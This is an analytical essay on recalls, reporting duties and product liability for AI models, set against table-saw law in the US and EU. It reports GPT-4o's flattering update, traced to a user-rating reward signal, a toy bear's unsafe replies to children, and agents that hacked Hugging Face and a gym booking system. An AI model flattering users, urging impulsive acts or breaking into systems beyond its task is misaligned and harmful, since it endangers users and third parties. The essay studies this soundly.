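### How OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more alarming behaviour, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns.

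OpenAI traced the problem to how it scored the model's answers during training. In this kind of training, the company rates the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to write more of what scores well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

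OpenAI's testing before release missed the model's flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could support their concern, and it released the update based on the users' reactions. The user trial couldn't have caught the defect, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the flattery made the answers more likeable. A saw company would have the same problem if it tested a saw without a guard by asking woodworkers whether they liked using it.

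On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each user's message, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, compared with more than four years between the first treadmill complaint and the recall. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

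The correction was so fast because users of a hosted model never have a copy of the model. The app sends each message to the provider's computers, which add the system prompt, run the model and send back only the answer. The provider can change the product for everybody by editing the prompt, adding a filter or directing messages to different weights. Users don't have to read a notice and can't decline the repair, so the correction rate is in effect 100 per cent.

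The same arrangement lets a provider distribute a defect just as quickly. Emerson took nearly four decades to put 3.7 million badly guarded saws into people's homes, while OpenAI delivered a worse GPT-4o to its users in two days. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. A rollback can't reverse what people have already done on a model's advice, and it helps only if the earlier version was sound. OpenAI restored the version that was in use when Adam Raine died earlier that month, and his parents say that version was also defective.

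OpenAI's posts also did not include information that a compulsory US recall notice normally must, such as the number and description of injuries and the dates on which the CPSC received information about them. The posts explain the technical failure candidly but do not state how many people were harmed. A reporting duty like the one in section 15 might therefore be useful for hosted models even when the provider fixes the problem within days, because the regulator would learn what had happened to users.

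### How GPT-4o was retired

The later withdrawal of GPT-4o was a different kind of event. In August 2025 OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had earlier asked for more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

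OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because of low demand, as only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That share of the previous spring's 500 million weekly users would be half a million people. OpenAI did not describe the retirement as a safety measure, although several families were by then suing over what the model had written.

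OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-4o would remain available through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A teenager could no longer choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT but might still talk to it in someone else's app. If the model was defective, this was like taking a saw off Sears's shelves while still supplying it to contractors. Keeping GPT-4o in the API may have been sensible for business customers who had tested their software against it, but a regulator ordering a recall would need to cover both ChatGPT and the API.

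The protests in August showed that some users had become attached to GPT-4o and treated its removal as a loss, which seldom happens when a tool is recalled. Recall law contains a small protection for owners. When the CPSC judges whether a remedy is adequate, it must consider whether the repair or replacement changes what the product is meant to do. A chatbot made less agreeable is arguably a different product to the people who liked it best, but they may also be the people it was harming.

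### The AI teddy bear

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, sent a child's words over the internet to a language model, by default GPT-4o, and spoke the answer. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published the results of tests on several AI toys. Kumma had told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches in a home and how to light a match, and in longer conversations it had discussed sexual fetishes in detail.

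FoloToy suspended sales of all its AI toys and promised a safety audit. OpenAI separately suspended FoloToy's access to its models for breaking its usage policies. Stopping sales protected families that had not yet bought a toy, while OpenAI's decision could affect toys already in homes, because toys that depend on its models cannot talk without them. No company could have remotely disabled radial arm saws that had already been sold.

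About a week later FoloToy put Kumma back on sale, saying it had tested and strengthened the toy's safeguards. That is a short time to audit a product whose worst replies came only in long conversations, and the company was judging its own work. A recall overseen by the CPSC would at least have required the agency to agree to a plan.

A talking bear also fits US recall law more easily than other AI products do. It is a physical article for use at home, so FoloToy can't argue, as a chatbot company might, that it sells only a service. If the bear's design could seriously harm a child, section 15 would apply to the maker and to the shops that sold it. It is less clear whether the model's supplier has any duty to report, because the statute names manufacturers, distributors and retailers of consumer products, and a company that supplies answers over the internet may not be any of these.

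### Why nobody can call back an open-weight model

If Kumma had run on an open-weight model on FoloToy's own computers, the model's developer could not have cut off FoloToy's access as OpenAI did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all its weights and can run it without contacting the developer, which can't switch it off, change its instructions or see how people use it. They can also copy the weights exactly, fine-tune the model, compress it to run on a smaller machine, and publish the result under another name. Other people can then copy those versions too.

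Recalls of physical goods work partly because an owner who sends back the saw carriage no longer has a working saw. Returning a model file leaves the owner with a copy, so a refund doesn't remove the danger. Woodworkers also have a reason to fit the free guard, because they are usually the ones the saw would injure. Someone using a model for fraud or hacking puts other people at risk and wants the behaviour that the recall would remove.

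In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published an open-weight model called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and reposted them. The researchers had a better chance of recalling their model than most developers will have, because they acted almost at once and had found no specific danger that would have made people want to hide their copies.

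Still, developers and regulators have several useful things they can do after a release:

- The developer can take down the files and ask download sites such as Hugging Face to remove copies. This makes the model harder to find for casual users, though determined ones will look elsewhere.
- It can publish a notice describing the fault, which download sites can display next to the model and its derivatives.
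- It can release a corrected version. Companies that use the model honestly have good reason to switch, as a careful saw owner would.
- Regulators and customers can press the companies that run the model for others to replace it or add filters.

Pressure on those companies is probably most effective for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for a home computer, so most people who use it presumably rent access from a company, which can change the model for all its customers at once. Attackers who run the model themselves would be unaffected.

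The remedies therefore work best against accidents. If an open-weight model gave dangerous medical advice, the hospitals and app makers using it would want to know and would install a fix. If it could help design a pathogen, people who wanted that help would not install the fix, and they would learn from the recall notice which model to keep.

### Recall powers and reporting duties in the European Union

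Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million, many times the American cap for late reporting.

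The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A provider that hosts its model can do both by switching off access in Europe. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it by removing the download, but can't disable copies that people already have. The Commission therefore has most of its influence over open models before release, when a developer who fears a fine may decide to test more thoroughly or keep the weights private.

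European authorities could learn of a problem through two sets of reporting duties. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security, and must send a fuller notification within 72 hours.

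| Law | What a company must report | First deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15 | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, even with no injury | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | $17.15 million for a related series |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
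| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The American duty starts earliest, because a company must report a dangerous defect even if it has not yet hurt anyone. The Cyber Resilience Act also sets a 24-hour limit, but its duty applies in far fewer cases. If a hacker broke into an internet-connected toy bear and spoke to a child through it, the maker would have to report within a day. The duty would probably not apply if the bear told the child where to find matches because its model was badly designed, since no attacker would be involved.

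The Act fits altered open-weight models no better. Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited when a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who removes the refusals from a model on their own computer owns that system, so the developer would have nothing to report under this definition, however widely the altered version spread.

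## Liability and safety laws written for software and AI

Reporting duties and recall powers don't compensate people already hurt by a product. In the European Union, the main law on compensation is Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must pass a national law with the required content by that date. Because directives bind governments, a person hurt in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a manufacturer under the directive itself. The judge must still interpret the older national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

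The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), like American strict liability, requires the injured person to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. A company can't use its terms of service to avoid liability, and national law can't cap what it owes.

### Software as a product

The directive's definition of a product includes software. According to recital 13, this applies whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Character Technologies' argument in *Garcia* that its chatbot wasn't a tangible good would fail in Europe.

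The other half of the *Garcia* dispute, over design and content, could return in a different form. Recital 13 excludes information, including the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. A publisher is therefore not liable under these rules for a printed recipe that poisons someone, and a chatbot company could argue the same about a bad answer. The better reading favours the injured person, because a chatbot's answer comes from running software, and under recital 32 a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. No court has had to decide the point yet.

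The directive also covers liability for a talking toy like the Kumma bear. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer integrates it or agrees to its integration. A toymaker would therefore be liable for the language model that generates its bear's answers, and the model's supplier could also be liable if the model was defective. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the injured family can sue the importer.

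Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Companies can't claim.

### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, although European judges ask what the public at large may expect, taking into account who the product is for. The injured person doesn't have to present a reasonable alternative design.

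Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the typical behavior of children (Recital 31). Carlos Osorio, whose hand slipped into a saw blade, fits the first example well, and a teenager confiding in a homework chatbot may fit the second. Wilson Hood fits less well because he deliberately removed his saw's guards.

Under the same recital, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Ryobi's seven warnings would therefore not have settled Hood's case in Europe as they did in Maryland. The court would first have to decide whether the saw was safe enough. Hood might still have lost, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. Likewise, small print saying that a chatbot may make mistakes would not by itself protect its maker if the chatbot told people to do dangerous exercises.

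The directive is easier on manufacturers when a safer alternative exists. Under article 7, a product isn't defective for the sole reason that a better one is or later becomes available. A German woodworker who loses a finger on a new €200 saw can't win just by showing that a competitor sells one that would have stopped. He would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect flesh detection on a cheap saw, which is difficult while most saws lack it. Massachusetts law was more favourable to Osorio, because the jury could compare the saw he used directly with a safer design.

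The rule on better products helps safety because it gives a European toolmaker less reason than an American one to fear that selling a safer saw will be used as evidence that its ordinary saws are defective. The rule protects an AI company that releases a safer model in the same way. By contrast, a court must take into account any recall or other safety measure by the company, although under recital 34 such a measure doesn't create a presumption of defect. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update looks like a safety measure of this kind, while the launch of GPT-5 looks like a better product.

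### Updates and modifications

In Europe, manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Reed-Prentice won in New York on similar grounds because its customer had cut a hole in a sound safety gate. The European defence does not cover anything still within the manufacturer's control, and under recital 19 that control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

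The provider of a hosted model is therefore in control until it shuts the model down. If an update introduces a defect, the provider can't defend itself by arguing that the original version was safe. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, although the directive doesn't impose a general duty to update. Recital 51 relieves a manufacturer of liability if the customer never installs the update.

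These rules fit open-weight developers awkwardly. A developer can supply updates by publishing a corrected version, but it can't install them on anyone's machine. Recital 51 suggests that publishing the fix should be enough. A developer that learns of a dangerous flaw and publishes nothing has a much weaker defence, which is probably the right result, since publishing a notice and a new file takes little effort.

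Someone who alters a product can take the manufacturer's place. The directive first looks to existing safety rules for what counts as a "substantial modification". If they set no threshold, a change qualifies when it meets two conditions:

1. it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
2. it creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the level of risk.

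Anyone who makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the product commercially counts as its manufacturer. Retraining a general model to write malware would probably meet both conditions, while teaching it a hospital's house style would meet neither unless the training also weakened its safeguards.

Under the first condition, if a developer's risk assessment predicted that people would remove the model's refusals, a person who does so may not become the manufacturer. Oddly, a vaguer assessment might therefore shift more responsibility to the modifier. The effect is limited, because a developer that predicted the change could still argue that the defect arose later. A judge is also unlikely to reward a company for failing to predict something that happens to nearly every popular open model.

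An AI system counts as newly on the market from the date a company's update or the system's own continued learning substantially changes it. A chatbot launched years ago could therefore come under the new rules, whereas a table saw sold on 8 December 2026 stays under the 1985 rules for as long as it lasts. The date also matters because claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. A cabinet saw that lasts more than twenty years would be outside the directive for more than half its life.

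### How much the injured person must prove

The European Parliament and Council kept the burden of proof on the injured person but made it lighter. Once someone presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it in a form that a non-specialist can follow. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a rule requiring it to keep logs, or if the product obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use.

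If a defect is established and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes causation. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly about the missing label on Luis Liriano's meat grinder.

The provision most likely to matter for AI covers cases where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In those cases, the injured person need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example, and a claimant wouldn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make the case hard to prove.

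The company can rebut all of these presumptions. California's *Barker* rule goes further on design by putting the burden of proof on the maker, but it doesn't help plaintiffs prove causation, the hardest step in the chatbot suicide cases. The European rule helps them more with that step. A family would still face evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts, and could struggle to show that causation is "likely" when a death has several possible causes.

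Manufacturers aren't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was in their control, a defence that was unavailable under *Barker*. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. For a hosted model, the defence weakens over time because the relevant knowledge keeps growing while the provider remains in control.

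### The open-source exemption

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to Recital 14, this exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation. A volunteer who posts a program on a public repository should not have to insure against everything strangers do with it.

An open-weight release has to meet two conditions to benefit. First, it must be free and open-source software, which recital 14 describes as having openly shared source code that anyone can use, modify and redistribute. Many developers publish weights but not the training data or code, and some licences forbid particular uses, so it is uncertain whether these releases qualify.

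Second, the release must be non-commercial, and a free release can still be commercial. The directive covers products supplied commercially "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and recital 26 gives the example of free goods in a sponsoring campaign. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A university that posts a model for other researchers is probably exempt. A company that gives away weights to draw customers to its paid service probably isn't, though the recitals don't mention that business model and a court could disagree.

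### A free model, a paid app and an injury

A hypothetical case shows how these rules fit together. In 2027 a company in France publishes the weights of a general-purpose model for free. A small Spanish firm fine-tunes the model on physiotherapy notes and sells it as an exercise coach for €8 a month. A man recovering from back surgery tells the coach about his operation, follows its advice to lift heavy weights, and is readmitted to hospital. His losses come to €90,000.

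The Spanish firm is the easiest defendant to hold liable because it sold the app under its own name. That makes it a manufacturer, liable for defective components as well as its own work. People buying an exercise coach are entitled to expect that it won't recommend heavy lifting after back surgery. The firm's notice that the app doesn't give medical advice would not cure the defect. If the firm refused to hand over its test results and chat logs, the court would presume that the app was defective.

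If the French company's release was non-commercial and open source, the company is exempt, and under recital 15 only the Spanish firm is liable, even for a flaw in the original weights. If the release was commercial, the French company probably counts as the maker of a component, and the man must show that the component itself was defective.

The company would reply that its model gave cautious medical answers until the Spanish firm trained the caution out of it. That defence is strong if the fine-tuning was reckless, but weak if the safeguards collapsed after ordinary training on harmless notes, because the flaw was already present at release and a test would have found it. O'Brien and colleagues found that one leading safeguard could fail in roughly this way.

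The company's licence is also a problem. Under article 4, a modification falls within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it or consents to it, and a licence that lets anyone fine-tune the model looks like authorisation. If so, the company can't use the defence that the defect arose later. Recital 18 helps the company a little, since merely making integration technically possible, or not prohibiting it, doesn't amount to consent. But that recital is about connecting components, and expressly permitting a modification goes further than not prohibiting it. This seems the most serious uncertainty for commercial open-weight developers. If courts read the article literally, a developer could be liable for defects that its licensees introduce without its knowledge, which is hard to justify when it can't check their work.

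Suppose the court finds both companies liable and cuts the award by 20 per cent because the man ignored severe pain, leaving €72,000. He can collect the whole amount from either company, and the two must settle their shares between themselves. If the Spanish firm has only €10,000 left, he can recover the other €62,000 from the French company. If the French company is exempt, he loses that €62,000 unless Spain has a compensation fund for such cases. The exemption protects open research, but it can leave people injured by small firms that build on that research without full compensation.

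If a criminal strips the refusals from the same model and uses it to hurt somebody, the directive doesn't let the manufacturer reduce its liability on the grounds that a third party contributed to the harm. But the manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective. Recital 46 describes foreseeable use in terms of lawful and readily predictable behaviour, which suggests that a model isn't defective just because a criminal can retrain it. American courts that protect the maker when an owner deliberately removes a guard would often reach the same result.

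### The proposal that Brussels withdrew

The European Commission had planned a second law, an AI liability directive, for claims based on fault. Its 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split on 22 October 2026 over whether to bring it back.

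The Socialists and the Greens called for new liability legislation so that AI companies would answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

Neither argument addresses the remaining gap in European law. The new product liability directive already treats a defective AI system much like an exploding charger, so van Sparrentak's comparison supports a law that Europe has passed. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate victims. Neither law would compensate Hugging Face for the accident that prompted the debate, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The directive gives no claim to companies,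 or to people who lose only money. Hugging Face would have to sue for fault under national law, without the help with proof that the withdrawn proposal offered.

Van Sparrentak also wants a new act to cover testing and development. This is a stronger point, because a model can do damage before any customer has bought it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), said it is difficult to assign responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. The product liability directive does this fairly well for the injured user in the example above, but it does very little for a business whose network someone else's AI agent has entered.

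### Suing AI developers in the United States

American proposals cover both injuries to users and damage by autonomous agents. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the closest American counterpart to the EU directive. It would class AI systems as products and give injured people a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A business that substantially modified a system could also be liable. Judges and juries would set the standard case by case, as they do for table saws. An open-weight developer would presumably be responsible for its model as released, and would dispute liability for what happened after release.

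AI agents became the main worry in 2026. Hawley called for new AI rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September, a position that Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. On 7 October, Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

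*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also wants to use liability to keep AI safe, but in place of new rules, and that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents. Their doubt is reasonable. Product liability in most states doesn't compensate purely financial losses, and the main federal computer crime statute requires intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company whose agent broke in without instructions. Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if Congress first gives victims a law they can sue under.

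For open-weight models, the hardest question is how to divide responsibility between operators and developers. A bill that names both leaves this to its detailed wording. If someone downloads a model and runs it as an agent on the internet, the operator can monitor and stop it, but the developer may not know it exists. Holding the two equally responsible would discourage open releases much more than hosted services, whose providers can at least check logs and shut the model off.

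### The three frontier bills

Three other proposals focus on frontier models, the most capable ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December, when none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would set the standards | Who would test models | Who would be liable for harm |
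|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Mainly a matter for existing law, or for Trahan's separate CLAIM Act |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by approving or refusing each release | Independent organisations | Mainly a matter for existing law |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Developers, for unintended actions of their models against third parties |

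Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as a bipartisan bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The original would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan's revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

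The change matters for injured people because American product liability is mostly state law. A federal minimum that leaves state law alone, as the mower rule did, supplements lawsuits, but a federal ceiling can protect a company from them even if the standard it meets is weak.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a licensing law, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe the act as writing the Trump administration's current approach into statute. The CPSC never had this power over saws. It could set a test, but a manufacturer that believed its saw met the test could sell it without permission.

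The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of the work. The outline also provides for civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Jacobs calls the bill a floor that states may build on.

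Hashim and colleagues describe no separate rules for open-weight developers in any of the three bills. Applying the same rules to everyone would burden open releases most, which is reasonable because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If Congress instead copied the open-weight exemption from the White House's voluntary framework into the MONITOR Act, the law would require licenses only for models that companies can still withdraw.

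The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for the unintended actions of their models, which would raise the problem of the downloaded agent again. The final text will have to settle whether a model still counts as the original developer's after a stranger has fine-tuned it. The EU directive's test of substantial modification is one possible answer, but it would bring the same difficulties as in the exercise coach example.

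Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. UK AISI found that open models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If that gap held, open models would match the hacking ability of the best closed models at enactment within four to seven months. That would be 11 to 14 months before the safety standards took effect, and the emergency power couldn't retrieve copies already released.

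## Where the comparison between power tools and AI holds

The EU directive and the American bills are based on the view that a model's developer should pay for some of the harm people do with it. Many developers disagree. Howard (2024), who runs an AI lab, made their case in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, which he addressed to the sponsors of a California bill that the governor later vetoed. He compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, and said the maker of such a tool can't ensure that nobody does harm with it. If the law makes the maker pay anyway, he argued, only big companies with legal departments will produce such tools. He wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses, such as those in healthcare, instead of the models. *Blenders Versus Bombs* criticizes the bill for the same reason, since it could have made developers liable if someone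 used a model to cause $500 million in damage.

Howard is right that no developer can guarantee how strangers will behave, but injury law seldom requires that. The jury in Osorio's case only had to decide whether Ryobi should have sold a safer saw. Table saws are general-purpose tools too, and their makers have stayed in business while being held liable for some foreseeable misuse. Howard's worry about small firms is better founded, since the flesh-detection rule would have pushed several of them to buy a licence or leave the market. Regulating uses works when the user is a hospital with a reputation to lose, but it does little to stop an anonymous fraudster who is already breaking the law.

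### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that makers should usually pay for misuse, including deliberate misuse. If millions of people use a product, some of them will be careless, tired or malicious, and telling them to behave won't change that. Wentworth gives the example of an aircraft, possibly the B-52, whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they landed, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever.

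Liability also leaves the maker a choice that a ban would remove. A railway that is liable for crops burned by its sparks can install better equipment, pay the farmers, or close if the fires cost more than the trains are worth. Wentworth would put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which he thinks is usually the maker. He opposes punitive damages because a penalty far above the actual harm works like a ban.

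A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that carelessness and malice are different problems. One design change can spare millions of users the effort of being careful, but a malicious user will try to get around it. Refraining from malice also takes no effort, so by Wentworth's rule the malicious user should pay. Wentworth then suggested that the maker should pay the victim and recover the money from the culprit. This matters when a culprit does far more damage than he can pay for, as in a mass shooting.

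The cheapest precaution for an AI model depends on timing. A hosted provider can act at any time, but an open-weight developer has to act before release, for example by filtering the training data. Wentworth's rule therefore supports holding open-weight developers responsible for what they did before release, but gives much less support to making them pay for all later harm.

### Courts, regulators and contracts

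Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would go further than Wentworth for the most advanced models. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. A contributor to the Institute for Law & AI's blog explains why ordinary negligence might be too weak. After a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but never whether he needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer used the usual safety techniques without ever considering whether anyone should have built the model.

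Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disagrees. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he doubts that a jury would excuse a developer because its model was unpredictable. He defends negligence as the main rule for AI because a developer gets only part of the benefit from its model, so making it pay for all the harm would lead it to restrict the model too much. For example, a model that explained safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine would help many people, but a developer liable for every overdose would probably block such answers. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

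Ramakrishnan would still make some cases easier to bring. If a model encourages a user to kill himself, the family could go to a jury with no other proof that the developer was careless. That would give people like the Raines part of what California's *Barker* rule gives them, without a court having to decide that a chatbot is a product.

Ramakrishnan and Sharkey differ most on whether lawsuits reveal information or keep it hidden. Sharkey sees product liability as a transitional measure that would produce the evidence regulators need to write good rules. Her model is drug regulation, in which injury suits reveal hazards that trials missed and the Food and Drug Administration can then require new warnings. Ramakrishnan replies that a company has less reason to look for dangers if its own reports will become evidence against it. Lawsuits can have both effects, forcing a company to hand over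 existing documents and discouraging it from writing new ones. The treadmill maker that held back hundreds of complaints shows that companies may conceal hazards even when a statute requires them to report.

Society depends on AI companies to discover the risks of their own models, so Ramakrishnan concludes that officials or independent experts must be able to check that work before harm occurs. Sharkey also expects that models will eventually be regulated before release, so the two disagree mainly about how much lawsuits can do until then. Sharkey no longer treats product liability as the one framework for AI. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), she and Kenneth Abraham argue that different uses and harms need different rules, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and special statutes.

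In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposes broad liability, calls the growth of American product liability after the 1960s a failure. Insurance for day-care centres became so expensive that many nearly had to close, vaccine makers left the market, and juries overruled expert regulators. He cites a San Francisco jury that awarded $289 million, later cut to $21 million, to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered it an unlikely cause. These problems are real, but the table saw record is different. Regulators found that a safer design was worth having, and lawsuits barely changed the market.

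The first of the two alternatives Ball offers in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is a safe harbour, which protects companies from lawsuits if they follow a regulator's rules or agreed best practices. Its value depends on how good those practices are. A safe harbour based on the voluntary table saw standard would have protected every maker that fitted a modular guard, even though the number of injuries stayed flat. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that voluntary AI standards already matter in court, because American judges treat common practice as one part of deciding what was reasonable. A company therefore gets some credit for following a standard, but a jury can still find the standard too weak.

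Ball's second idea is for AI agents to negotiate contracts between developers and business customers that set who pays for what. This could suit a florist and a software company, but one of his readers asked what happens to an injured stranger who has signed nothing. Ball says the contracts could include payments to third parties, but neither side has much reason to agree to those payments unless a law requires them.

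Slow courts are a problem for everyone who relies on lawsuits. Fathom, an AI policy organisation where Ball is a fellow, argues that a verdict will come too late to tell companies what counts as reasonable care. Osorio's appeal ended more than six years after his injury, and Ryobi's competitors were still selling much the same saw. By contrast, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than six months after the Raines sued over it.

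### Who gets hurt, and whether anyone meant it

A table saw mostly hurts the person using it, so buyers have a reason to pay for safety, and some did pay more for a SawStop. The comparison works fairly well for chatbots that harm their own users, as alleged in the *Garcia* and *Raine* suits. But the buyer of an AI model often puts other people at risk. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a suit over deepfake images, which can harm people who have never used the software. Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user got what he wanted, so he had no reason to pay for a safer agent.

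Product liability law handles strangers badly for the same reason. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer maker partly because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect, a test that ignores what the victims expected. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law fits AI better because it covers anyone a company foreseeably endangers. Lawfare likewise argues that developers already owe this duty to people who are not their customers. Unlike an unsold saw, an unsold model can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and negligence law covers that harm too.

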